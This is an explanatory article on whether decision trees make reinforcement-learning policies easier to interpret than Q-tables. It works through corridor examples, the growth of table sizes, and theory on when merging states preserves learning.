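# Q-tables and decision trees in reinforcement learning: does grouping states make a policy easier to learn from?

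## Tables, decision trees and the claim about grouped states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The simplest methods store what the agent has learned in a table, with one number for every combination of situation and action. Many larger systems store it in the weights of a neural network, which people cannot easily read. Another option is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, which appeals to researchers who want to understand the finished agent as well as run it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and listed ten works that learn a decision tree directly and seventeen that train a tree to imitate another kind of agent.

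In *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees*, Custode and Iacca (2020), two computer scientists at the University of Trento, argued that an agent's knowledge is easier to extract from a tree than from a table because the tree groups situations and drops irrelevant details. The argument takes up only a few sentences of their preprint, and it depends on technical concepts that need explaining first.

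### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered from left to right, with a charger in cell 7. At each step the robot receives a description of its situation, called the state, which consists of its cell number and whether the corridor light is on. It then takes an action, left or right, and receives a reward of −1. A move into an end wall leaves it where it was. The episode ends when the robot reaches the charger. The light has no effect on the robot's movement, its rewards or when the episode ends.

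The return is the total reward the robot collects. If it starts in cell 4 and goes straight to the charger, its return is −3; extra steps lower the return. In many tasks, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but the corridor doesn't need discounting, so γ = 1. A policy is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. The best policy in the corridor is to go right in cells 1 to 6 and left in cells 8 to 10.

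A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. In cell 4, going right is worth −3. Going left is worth −5, since the robot wastes one step and needs another to undo it. These are the correct values for the whole corridor:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −7 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
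| Right | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

This is half of a Q-table. The other half, for when the light is on, is identical, so the full table has 36 entries. To act, the robot finds its column and takes the action with the higher value.

The robot starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects a single entry after each step. There are two standard rules for making this correction. One of them, SARSA, takes its name from the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

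Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate (the reward plus the value of the next state) and the old entry. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old entry.

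SARSA and Q-learning give different updates because a learning agent has to explore. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes it picks one at random. SARSA uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action.

Suppose that, partway through training, the entry for going right from cell 4 stands at −2. The robot goes right, receives −1 and arrives in cell 5, where the current entries are −1.5 for right and −2.5 for left. Let α be 0.5. Q-learning uses the better of the two:

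−2 + 0.5 × [−1 + (−1.5) − (−2)] = −2.25

If the robot's next move happens to be an exploratory step to the left, SARSA uses the worse one:

−2 + 0.5 × [−1 + (−2.5) − (−2)] = −2.75

Had the next move been to the right, both rules would have given −2.25.

A textbook exercise shows how Q-learning and SARSA differ in behaviour. An agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for each fall, and moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off when it moves at random. SARSA takes the random moves into account and learns a longer, safer route, so it gets more reward during training. Both methods still give a reader the same kind of result, a table with one number per state and action.

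### From a table to a tree

Each entry in a table is separate, so when the robot corrects its value for cell 4, the entries for cell 5 and for cell 4 with the light on don't change. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values under suitable learning rates, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In a large problem, it will never see most of the states.

Function approximation replaces the table by a rule with fewer parameters, which computes values or actions for many states at once. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the new rule as Q_w(s, a), where w stands for the parameters, and trains it by reducing the square of the familiar gap:

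( r + γ max Q_w(s′, ·) − Q_w(s, a) )²

Changing w shifts the values of many states together, unlike changing one entry in a table. Experience in one state therefore affects the value estimates for others, which can help or hurt learning. When w is the weights of a neural network, no single weight corresponds to a particular state, so a reader can't look up a state's value in the weights.

A decision tree is also a function approximator, but its parts are visible. Each inner node holds a split, a test such as "is the cell number below 7?". Each end point is a leaf, which gives the same values and the same action to every state that reaches it. The corridor needs only one split, with the agent going right if the cell number is below 7 and left otherwise. If ℓ(s) is the leaf that state s reaches, the tree's estimate is Q(ℓ(s), a). In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making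 in Supply Chain Management*, Genetti, Longobardi and Iacca (2025) call the states that reach one leaf an "aggregated state", and they apply the Q-learning update to the leaf as they would to a table entry.

The tree uses four numbers where the table used 36. It leaves out the light, because no split tests it, and the only cell number it keeps is the threshold at 7. The policy is still perfect, but the tree no longer shows how far away the charger is, only its direction. In the table, the values for going right run from −6 in cell 1 to −1 in cell 6, whereas the leaf has a single number for all six cells.

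Building such a tree requires choosing the splits and an action for each leaf. Custode and Iacca use an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds and selects whole trees, to choose the splits, and Q-learning to choose the actions. Genetti and colleagues use the same combination to decide, for example, which orders a company should make itself and which it should outsource.

Splits come in two main types. An axis-aligned tree (Custode and Iacca say "orthogonal") tests one variable at a time. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of several. Both types appear in their experiments on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The state has four variables: the cart's position x and speed v, and the pole's angle θ and angular speed ω. One of their best axis-aligned trees has two splits. It moves the cart left if ω is below 0.074 and θ is below 0.022, and right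 otherwise. The best oblique tree has a single split and moves right whenever

−0.274x − 0.543v − 0.904θ − 0.559ω < −0.169

With two variables, axis-aligned splits divide the plane into rectangles, while oblique splits divide it along slanted lines. One slanted line can replace a staircase of rectangles, so oblique trees are often smaller, but they are not always easier to follow. Custode and Iacca called the two-split tree "extremely easy to interpret" but needed more than a page of algebra and approximation to interpret the one-split tree, even though the one-split tree scores as simpler on the complexity formula they use.

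### Transparent is not the same as interpretable

The argument depends on the distinction between "transparent" and "interpretable", which people often use interchangeably. A model is transparent if people can inspect all of it, whatever its size. It is interpretable if a person who inspects it can understand it in reasonable time. A Q-table is always transparent, but it may not be interpretable.

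The best-known treatment of the problem is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton groups three properties under "transparency", and one of them, simulatability, is close to what "interpretable" means above. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once, or can work through every calculation behind an output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has its own intuitive explanation, as when a tree node is described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a unique solution.

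Lipton warned that no family of models is interpretable by nature. He wrote that deep decision trees and unwieldy lists of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. He also noted that a tree's size can be measured by its total number of nodes or by the length of one path from root to leaf, and that the total can grow much faster than the path. So a person may be able to follow any single decision of a tree without understanding the tree as a whole.

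Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but the point also applies to Q-tables, if anything more clearly. To follow one decision, a reader finds one state and compares a handful of numbers, which stays easy with ten million states if the table can be searched. A huge table is about as decomposable as a model can be, but nobody can simulate the whole of it.

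Later work on trees makes the same distinction. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) treats trees with a linear formula in each leaf as decomposable at any size, but as simulatable only if they are not too deep and the inputs make sense to a reader. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason. Custode and Iacca agree, citing Lipton and noting that under their own complexity formula a huge tree is as hard to interpret as a black box. Any advantage of trees over tables therefore holds only while the tree can stay small.

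### The claim and its three parts

The claim appears in section 5.2.2 of the preprint, where Custode and Iacca compare their trees with a program that a user named Amit had published for Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Amit's program keeps a SARSA table. Custode and Iacca write that methods of this kind are transparent, but that their interpretability "depends heavily on the number of states and actions". They describe this table as "easily interpretable" but say that their trees are more so, based on a complexity score of 381.5 for the table and 106.8 for their best-scoring tree.

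The paper's explanation, which opens with "In our opinion", is that the trees do better because using them as function approximators leads to the "grouping" of some of the table's states. The paper also describes grouping as especially useful for extracting knowledge, since it keeps only "the variables and the thresholds that have a big impact on the policy" and discards "irrelevant details".

Custode's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats the passage almost word for word but removes the hedge. "In our opinion, this is due to" becomes "This is due to", and the "big impact" becomes an "impact". The thesis reports no new experiment to support the added confidence. (It also describes the table's interpretability as "higher" than that of the trees, which reverses the argument. Presumably he meant its complexity.)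 Both texts include an ablation study, which removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. The study removes Q-learning and keeps the tree, so it cannot show what grouping does. Both texts base the comparison with the table on a formula and the authors' own reading of their trees, without testing other readers.

This explanation is still plausible, and the corridor behaves as it predicts. But the explanation combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

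One is that tables become harder to read as they grow. Every added variable multiplies the number of states, so there is more to read, but a larger table isn't always harder to understand. In the corridor table, values rise towards the charger from both sides, and a corridor of a thousand cells would have the same obvious pattern. Large tables that people can still understand, perhaps as a picture, would count against the claim.

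Another part of the claim is that a tree can group states without losing what matters. Whether it can depends on where the tree splits them. If the corridor's threshold is moved from 7 to 5, the tree looks just as simple, but a robot that starts in cell 4 now moves right to cell 5, where the tree sends it back left, and it repeats this forever. Even with the right threshold, the tree leaves out the distances, which may or may not matter to the person reading it. Testing this part means comparing the returns of trees and tables on the same task, and checking whether an agent can still learn properly when many states share one value.

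The last claim is that the variables a tree keeps are the ones that drive the policy. A variable that no split tests cannot affect what the tree does, so in one sense the claim is true by definition for the variables a tree leaves out. It is not automatically true for the ones it keeps. Custode and Iacca run each finished tree for 100 episodes, delete the nodes that no state has reached, and collapse any split whose two leaves carry the same action. Some irrelevant details are therefore removed by this separate clean-up step and not by the grouping itself.

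A more interesting interpretation is that the variables left in the tree are the ones that matter for acting well, so a reader learns something true about the task. But a tree can earn a perfect return and still mislead a reader about which variables matter. Suppose the corridor light were on whenever the robot stood in cells 1 to 6 and off everywhere else. A tree that tested only the light would send the robot to the charger every time, and a reader would conclude that the light was what mattered.

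## Why a table of values is readable only while it is small

Whether someone can read a Q-table depends on what they want to find out. Looking up one state is the easiest task, and it stays easy at any size if the table can be searched. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), a paper about copying neural-network policies into simpler models, gives small tables as a simple example of a policy that users can understand by looking at the values.

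Summarising the whole policy is harder, because a reader who wants a rule such as "go right below cell 7" has to scan all the rows to find where the preferred action changes.

Finding out which variables matter takes even more work, because the reader has to compare rows that differ in only one variable. In the corridor, this means comparing the rows for light on and light off in each of the nine cells. The reader also has to decide whether a variable matters if it changes the values but not the best action.

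### How fast a table grows

Many tasks have continuous variables, such as speed, which a table can store only after someone has cut their range into intervals, called bins. With m bins for each of d variables, and |A| actions, the number of entries is

mᵈ × |A|

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that a robot with six variables, 20 bins for each and five actions needs a table with 320 million entries. The same formula gives table sizes for the three tasks that Custode and Iacca used. Mountain Car has two variables and three actions, and CartPole has four variables and two actions. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. It has six continuous variables and two yes-or-no variables, which record whether each leg is touching the ground.

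| Task | States with 20 bins | Entries | Reading time at one entry per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 20² = 400 | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| CartPole | 20⁴ = 160,000 | 320,000 | 3.7 days |
| Lunar Lander | 20⁶ × 2² = 256 million | 1.02 billion | 32 years |

Coarser bins don't help enough. With ten bins per variable, Lunar Lander still needs 16 million entries.

Comparing rows becomes impractical even sooner than one would expect from these numbers. To check whether the cart's position affects the best action in CartPole, a reader would have to compare the 20 rows in each of 8,000 groups, one group for each combination of the other three variables.

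Tables also grow quickly when the agent has to remember the past. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers a market in which five sellers each choose from 20 prices and remember the last three rounds. The storage estimate in its appendix is "terabytes", which is far too low, because the formula given there yields 20²⁰ entries, or about 10²⁶.

### Small tables can be unreadable too

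Economists have used Q-learning to study whether pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. In a standard version of the experiment, two simulated firms each choose one of 15 prices, and the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. Each firm's table therefore has 3,375 entries (225 states times 15 prices), about three times as many as the Mountain Car table above.

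Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these agents, stopped the learning and inspected the tables. Maps of the price chosen in each state looked like "salt-and-pepper", and only the prices the two agents had settled on made economic sense. They then wrote two policies by hand in a table of the same size, one of which charged a low price whenever the rival's last price had been below a threshold. The maps of these policies showed clean bands. So a table of this size can be readable if the policy has a simple pattern, but the learned policies didn't have one.

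Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the disorder to a lack of experience. The agents explored less as training went on, so they mostly visited states close to their usual prices. Entries for other states kept their starting values or reflected only a few samples. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) points out that each entry in a table is isolated. A well-tested entry therefore does not correct a badly tested one next to it.

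A finer grid makes this worse. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained agents with 200 prices for the same two million steps. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, and each step updates only one, so at least three quarters of the entries never changed.

*Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proposes letting entries share experience. When the agent updates one entry, it also updates others that a human designer considers similar, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. This could remove some of the noise, but the table stays just as large.

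Even tiny tables contain some noise. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid, and compares what a matching program learned with the exact solution. After 50,000 episodes, the program had learned an optimal action in 98.5% of states, averaged over ten runs. The errors were in states far from the start that the agent rarely visited.

Jueng had to count any of the best actions as correct, because a grid often has several that are equally good. If going down and going right are both optimal, tiny errors in the values determine which one ranks higher. A reader who sees the preferred action change between neighbouring cells can't tell whether the change marks a real boundary or a tie broken differently.

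Near-ties between action values can also make a policy much worse, and the risk is greater in trees than in tables. In two of Custode and Iacca's ten runs with oblique trees on Mountain Car, the values of two actions in one leaf became almost equal late in training, and the preferred action flipped. Both trees then scored −200, the worst possible result, and undoing the flip restored their scores to about −113 and −108. In a table, the same flip would have changed the action in only one cell, but a leaf can cover a large part of the state space.

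Finally, a Q-table lists values, but readers often want to know which action to take. In the corridor, the values run from −7 to −1, but those of the two actions in any one cell never differ by more than 2. Colouring the table by value would mostly show the distance to the charger, and the difference between left and right would be faint. In a long task, where one wasted step changes the return by only a tiny fraction, that difference can be even fainter.

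### What a table shows well

A Q-table is easier to read if we keep only the best action in each state and draw the result as a map. For Mountain Car, the map would be a square of 20 by 20 cells, with position along one side, speed along the other and a colour for each of the three actions. If the policy chooses the same action across large regions, a reader can see all 400 states at a glance and group them by eye, without needing a decision tree.

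The map can show more than a tree with one action per leaf can. Paler colours could mark cells where two actions are nearly tied, and a second map could show how often the agent visited each cell. Jueng's tool draws each grid cell as four triangles, one per action, coloured from red for low values to green for high ones, and marks the preferred action with an arrow. Students can export a record of every step and use it to draw a map of visits.

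Drawing the table as a map works well only with two variables. CartPole would need 400 maps, one for each combination of the other two variables, and Lunar Lander would need 640,000.

A very small table can be read directly. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a table to determine when a cheap language model should get advice from a stronger one during a long task. The state records the stage of the task (four options), whether the latest output shows an error (yes, no or no output yet) and whether the model has already received advice. This makes 24 states, with two actions in each. On a test set of software problems, the cheap model solved 18% alone and 48% with advice timed by the table. The stronger model solved 62% alone.

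The researchers could read the finished tables. In each one, asking for advice was the preferred action in only four to nine of the 24 states. Visit counts were important because the system stays silent by default in states it has never met, so a silent row could mean either a learned choice or a lack of experience. In the customer-service tasks, all the states that never came up in training involved an error, so silence in those rows is not evidence that the system had learned to handle those errors without help.

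Larger tables can still be useful to someone who analyses them with a program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the prices forward from all 225 states for every pair of agents. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Prices in these pairs would therefore recover after any disturbance. A forced price *increase* also set off the same kind of drop as one firm undercutting the other, although earlier researchers had interpreted the drop and recovery after undercutting as punishment. Reading the rows could not have shown this, but it was easy to compute with complete access to the policies.

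Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, also used a program to summarise pricing policies. They drew each pair of policies as a network, with an arrow from every state to the one that follows it, and measured the network's shape. One measure was how many states return to the usual prices through the same bottleneck. Across 1,800 pairs, the three most informative measures had absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 with an index of how far profits exceeded the competitive level. These measures could help a regulator decide which policies to investigate, but they fall far short of an understanding of any one policy.

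Researchers sometimes group states before mapping their values. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) presents its Q-tables as interpretable and uses coloured maps of the values to show which tactics the agent prefers in a strategy game. Mapping the raw states directly was infeasible because one state could belong to several groupings of the units, each with its own actions and values. The published maps therefore combine states by the number of groups the units form.

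### The grid is already a grouping

Pure tables are rare in practice. *On Learning with Imperfect Representations* (Kalyanakrishnan and Stone, 2011) lists 20 applications of reinforcement learning. Eleven had continuous states and used function approximation. Seven of the other nine also used function approximation. The remaining two were a system for executing stock trades and a game-playing program that used a table for only some of its states. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone found the examples by browsing journals and conference papers, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Neural networks have since spread to many large tasks, so tables have probably not become more common.

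*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) notes that a table cannot have a separate entry for every state when the states are continuous. Dividing the variables into bins solves this by treating all the states in a bin as one. Mountain Car has continuous states, so any table for it already groups them, including the SARSA table that Custode and Iacca compared with their trees. Grouping alone therefore cannot explain why a tree would be easier to read. Unlike a table, which normally uses a uniform grid chosen in advance, a tree can put its boundaries wherever they are useful.

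The choice of grid can easily go wrong. Imperial College London's course page *Comparing Model-Free RL Algorithms* divides each CartPole variable into five bins, which gives 625 states. Five equal bins over the full range of pole angles would put everything from −0.084 to 0.084 radians in the middle bin, so the agent couldn't tell from the angle whether a nearly upright pole was leaning left or right. The two-split tree from Custode and Iacca has its angle threshold inside that bin, at 0.022 radians. The cart's speed and the pole's angular speed have no limits, so the designer also has to decide where the grid should end.

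A programming assignment from the University of Illinois has students build a table for Mountain Car and warns that the default number of bins may not work. It also tells them to base the reward on the car's exact position, so that they don't lose the reward "due to discretization". The finish is at position 0.5. With 20 equal bins between −1.2 and 0.6, one bin runs from 0.42 to 0.51, so it contains positions on both sides of the finish.

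Hand-made grids work best when there are few variables to divide. Salem, Cuevas Perez and Rabia (2025), in *A TinyML Reinforcement Learning Approach for Energy-Efficient Light Control*, use a Q-table on a cheap microcontroller to adjust greenhouse lamps, dividing the reading from one light sensor into 64 states. They describe tabular Q-learning as simple and interpretable, but warn that adding variables such as temperature and humidity would make the table impractical. With 64 bins for each of those two, the table would have 262,144 states.

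A uniform grid is wasteful because it has the same resolution everywhere. If a CartPole policy needs a more precise boundary near the upright position, halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of states by 16. A designer can use narrower bins only near the upright position, but has to know in advance where they will help. A tree can add a single split there, but the learning method has to search for a good place to put it, which a grid doesn't require.

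The choice of grid also affects what a reader can learn. Sowietzki and colleagues decided before training to record the stage of the task, errors and earlier advice, and they left out how many requests for advice remained. Their table is easy to read largely because people had already chosen the variables and grouped the states. The reader learns which action the agent prefers in each group, but not whether those were the right groups. If a tree chooses its own splits, it also learns the boundaries, so a reader might discover a threshold that nobody had thought of.

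## What happens to learning when a tree merges states

A reader could learn more from a tree whose boundaries are chosen automatically than from a hand-made grid. But if the agent learns with the tree, all the states in a leaf share one set of Q-values during training. The agent then needs less experience, but it can end up with a bad policy even when the tree can represent a good one.

### Updating a leaf

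Q-learning on a tree uses the same rule as Q-learning on a table, with the leaf ℓ(s) in place of the state s:

Q(ℓ(s), a) ← Q(ℓ(s), a) + α [ r + γ max Q(ℓ(s′), ·) − Q(ℓ(s), a) ]

In the corridor, the tree with one split puts cells 1 to 6 in the same leaf. Suppose this leaf's values are −2 for right and −4 for left, and α is 0.5. The robot starts in cell 4 and goes right three times, which takes it to the charger:

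| Move | Reward plus value of next leaf | New value for right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 to 5 | −1 + (−2) = −3 | −2.5 |
| Cell 5 to 6 | −1 + (−2.5) = −3.5 | −3 |
| Cell 6 to 7 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −2 |

The value is back where it started, and another trip would take it through the same numbers. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the value settles at the point where the upward and downward corrections balance. Two moves in three lead back to the same leaf, and one reaches the charger, so

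Q = ⅔ (−1 + Q) + ⅓ (−1)

which gives Q = −3. The leaf's value is therefore an average over its states, and states where the robot goes right more often count for more. However, it is an average of the numbers in the middle column, not of the correct Q-values. The correct values for going right from cells 4, 5 and 6 are −3, −2 and −1, with an average of −2. The leaf's value is lower because the update doesn't distinguish between the cells. It treats every move as having a one-in-three chance of reaching the charger, which would take three moves on average.

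The result also depends on where the robot starts. If we ignore exploratory moves, a robot that always starts in cell 1 learns a value of −6, and one that always starts in cell 6 learns −1. The policy is correct in every case because going left never leaves the leaf, so its value settles 1 below that of going right.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved that Q-learning with merged states converges under certain conditions. The groups must stay fixed, and so must the exploration policy, which has to keep trying every action in every state. The values then converge with probability one to the solution of

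Q(ℓ, a) = Σ w(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(ℓ′ | s, a) max Q(ℓ′, ·) ]

The first sum is over the states s in leaf ℓ, and w(s) is the fraction of the agent's time in ℓ that it spends in s. R(s, a) is the expected reward, and P(ℓ′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in leaf ℓ′. The proof also covers "soft" groups, in which a state belongs to several groups with different probabilities. An ordinary tree is the special case in which each state belongs to only one group.

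The weights w(s) depend on the exploration policy. In a table, exploration affects how quickly the agent learns the correct values, but not what those values are. When states share a leaf, exploration also affects which values the agent learns, and sometimes which action looks best.

Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, A and B. At each step it chooses which room to be in next, and it earns a reward of 1 for changing rooms and 0 for staying. A tree with a single leaf merges the two rooms into one state. If the exploration policy chooses room B 95% of the time, the agent is nearly always in B, where only going to A earns a reward. With γ = 0, the leaf's values settle at 0.95 for going to A and 0.05 for going to B. If the exploration policy favours A instead, going to B gets the higher value.

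The main benefit of merging states is that the agent needs less experience. In the corridor, a move to the right from any of six cells updates the same number, so the robot can act sensibly in cells it has rarely visited. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often merge states when data are limited, but that it is hard to choose how coarsely to merge them. A coarser tree has fewer numbers to learn and so needs less data, but each number may be a poor fit for many of its states. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that having fewer states doesn't guarantee faster learning.

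The convergence proof by Singh and colleagues covers only what happens in the limit. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020) bounded the error after a finite number of steps. To their knowledge, this was the first such bound for Q-learning with merged states when the agent updates one entry at a time, as it does here.

### When merging is safe

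*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sets out five conditions for merging states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) A later paper by the same researchers, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises the guarantees for both Q-learning and planning (computing a policy from known rewards and transition probabilities).

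| What the merged states share | Does planning find a best policy? | What does Q-learning do? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Converges to a best policy |
| Q-values under every policy | Yes | Converges to a best policy |
| Optimal Q-values for every action | Yes | Converges to a best policy |
| Best action and its value | Yes | May not converge unless the exploration policy is fixed, but its preferred actions are still the best ones |
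| Best action only | Not always | Can converge to a worse policy |

The conditions become weaker from top to bottom. States that meet one condition also meet all those below it, so a weaker condition allows more merging.

"Same transitions" means that an action has the same probability of leading to each *group* of states from any of the merged states, though the exact next states may differ. In the corridor, cell 4 with the light on and cell 4 with the light off meet even this strictest condition, because the light doesn't affect rewards or movement. Merging every such pair halves the table with no risk to learning.

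Which variables matter depends on what the merged states must have in common. Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world with four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, and its cost depends on the current colour. If the merged states must have the same Q-values for every action, the agent has to keep X, Y and the colour. If only the best action and its value have to match, the agent can drop the colour, which affects only the value of an action it shouldn't take. If only the best action has to match, X is enough, but planning with X alone produces a policy that is not the best one in the full task.

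Custode and Iacca claimed that a tree keeps the variables with a big impact on the policy. In this grid world, X alone is enough to write down the best policy, but an agent that has to *find* that policy by planning or Q-learning may also need Y.

### Why sharing a best action is not enough

A task with two decisions and no discounting shows what can go wrong. In the starting state, s0, going up leads to s1 with a reward of 0, and going down leads to s2 with a reward of 1. The agent then chooses between actions a and b, and the episode ends with one of these rewards:

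| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 10 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | −5 |

The best policy is to go up and then take a, for a return of 10. Going down and taking a gives only 1. An agent with a table learns this easily, since its values in s0 converge to 10 for up and 1 for down.

Now suppose a tree puts s1 and s2 in one leaf, m. This looks harmless, because a is the best action in both. Let p be the share of the agent's visits to m in which it is really in s1. The leaf's values become

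Q(m, a) = 10p

Q(m, b) = −5(1 − p)

Action a has the higher value whatever p is, so the agent makes the right choice in the leaf. The trouble is in s0, where Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the next leaf:

Q(s0, up) = 0 + 10p

Q(s0, down) = 1 + 10p

Both moves lead to m, so the value of m cancels out of the comparison, and down always looks better by 1. The agent goes down and earns 1 instead of 10.

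More exploration wouldn't fix this. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time still goes up in 5% of episodes and usually collects the reward of 10. But with p = 0.05, the values in s0 are 0.5 for up and 1.5 for down. That reward raises both values equally because it goes into the shared leaf. SARSA fails for the same reason.

The merged tree can still express the best policy: go up in s0 and take a in m. A method that compared whole episodes would find this policy, because when the agent takes a in m, going up earns 10 and going down earns 1. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policies may still work when merged states share only their best action. This should help Custode and Iacca's method, because its evolutionary part compares whole trees, and a tree that merges s1 and s2 should score lower than one that separates them.

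*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a similar example. Its four states are described by two variables, X and Y, and one of the best policies ignores Y. Yet if the agent merges states that differ only in Y, it learns the wrong action when X = 0, because both actions lead to the same merged state and the wrong one gives a larger immediate reward. Jong and Stone credit Andrew McCallum with the general point, made in 1995, that the distinctions an agent needs to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

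In both examples the agent goes wrong one step before it reaches the merged states. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows that the choice in the merged states can go wrong too. His example has two states, which we can call poor and rich:

| Action | Reward in poor | Reward in rich | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always poor |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | Poor or rich, equally likely |

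If only immediate rewards count, α is better in both states. But an agent that always takes α is always in the poor state, so it averages 1/6 per step. One that always takes β spends half its time in the rich state and averages 1/4. If the two states share a leaf and these averages become the leaf's values, β looks better. The ranking can reverse only if the two averages cover different mixtures of states. If the agent tried both actions in the same mixture, α would average more because it gives a higher reward in each state.

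So a tree that an agent uses during learning should generally group states with similar values, while a tree that only describes a finished policy can group states by action. After training, no update uses the tree's values, so the problem in s0 cannot arise.

The corridor shows how much this difference can affect the size of a tree. No two cells have the same pair of Q-values, so a tree that met the third condition in the table would need nine leaves, one for each cell other than the charger. The two-leaf tree meets only the weakest condition. It still learns the right policy because each leaf has one action that moves the robot towards the charger and another that keeps it in the same leaf. The conditions are sufficient for merging to work, but not necessary.

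The small trees that are easiest to read often group states by action, which is the kind of grouping with the weakest guarantee for learning. This is a problem for the argument that grouping makes knowledge easier to extract.

### Finding out what to ignore

Jong and Stone propose a less risky way to merge states by action. Their agent merges states only within temporary sub-policies, which it can choose or ignore like any other action. If a sub-policy merges the wrong states, the agent can learn not to use it there.

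The idea of ignoring variables was tested on the Taxi task, in which a taxi collects a passenger from one of four places and takes them to another. The state's four variables have 500 possible combinations. The passenger's destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. A decision tree suits this pattern because it can test the destination only on the branch where the passenger is on board, whereas a table has to repeat the same pre-pickup actions for every destination.

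However, discovering that the destination could be ignored took a lot of training. Jong and Stone ran Q-learning 25 times, with about 75,000 steps per run, and applied a statistical test to the learned values. They used multiple runs because a single run can be misleading. In their four-state example, one run found an optimal policy, but its values were still inaccurate enough to make Y look important. They planned to do this training once and use what they learned in similar tasks.

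Finding the safe grouping with the fewest states is also computationally hard. In his thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, a tree-building algorithm has to use a grouping that works reasonably well, even if it isn't the smallest.

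### When Q-values are only nearly equal

In most tasks, few states have exactly the same Q-values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by merging states whose values are merely close. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that, for every action, the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most ε. If the agent then follows the best policy for the merged problem, its expected return from any state is at most

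2ε / (1 − γ)²

below the best possible.

The proof has three steps. First, the Q-values of the merged problem differ from the correct ones by at most ε/(1 − γ). The error can be larger than ε because each value depends on later values, which have errors of their own. Second, an action can look best in the merged problem only if its correct value is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best action's value. The factor of 2 covers the case where one action looks too good and the other looks too bad. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

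The bound is only useful if it is smaller than the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), so ε has to be below (1 − γ)/2:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible return | Bound on the loss | ε must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | 0.0005 |

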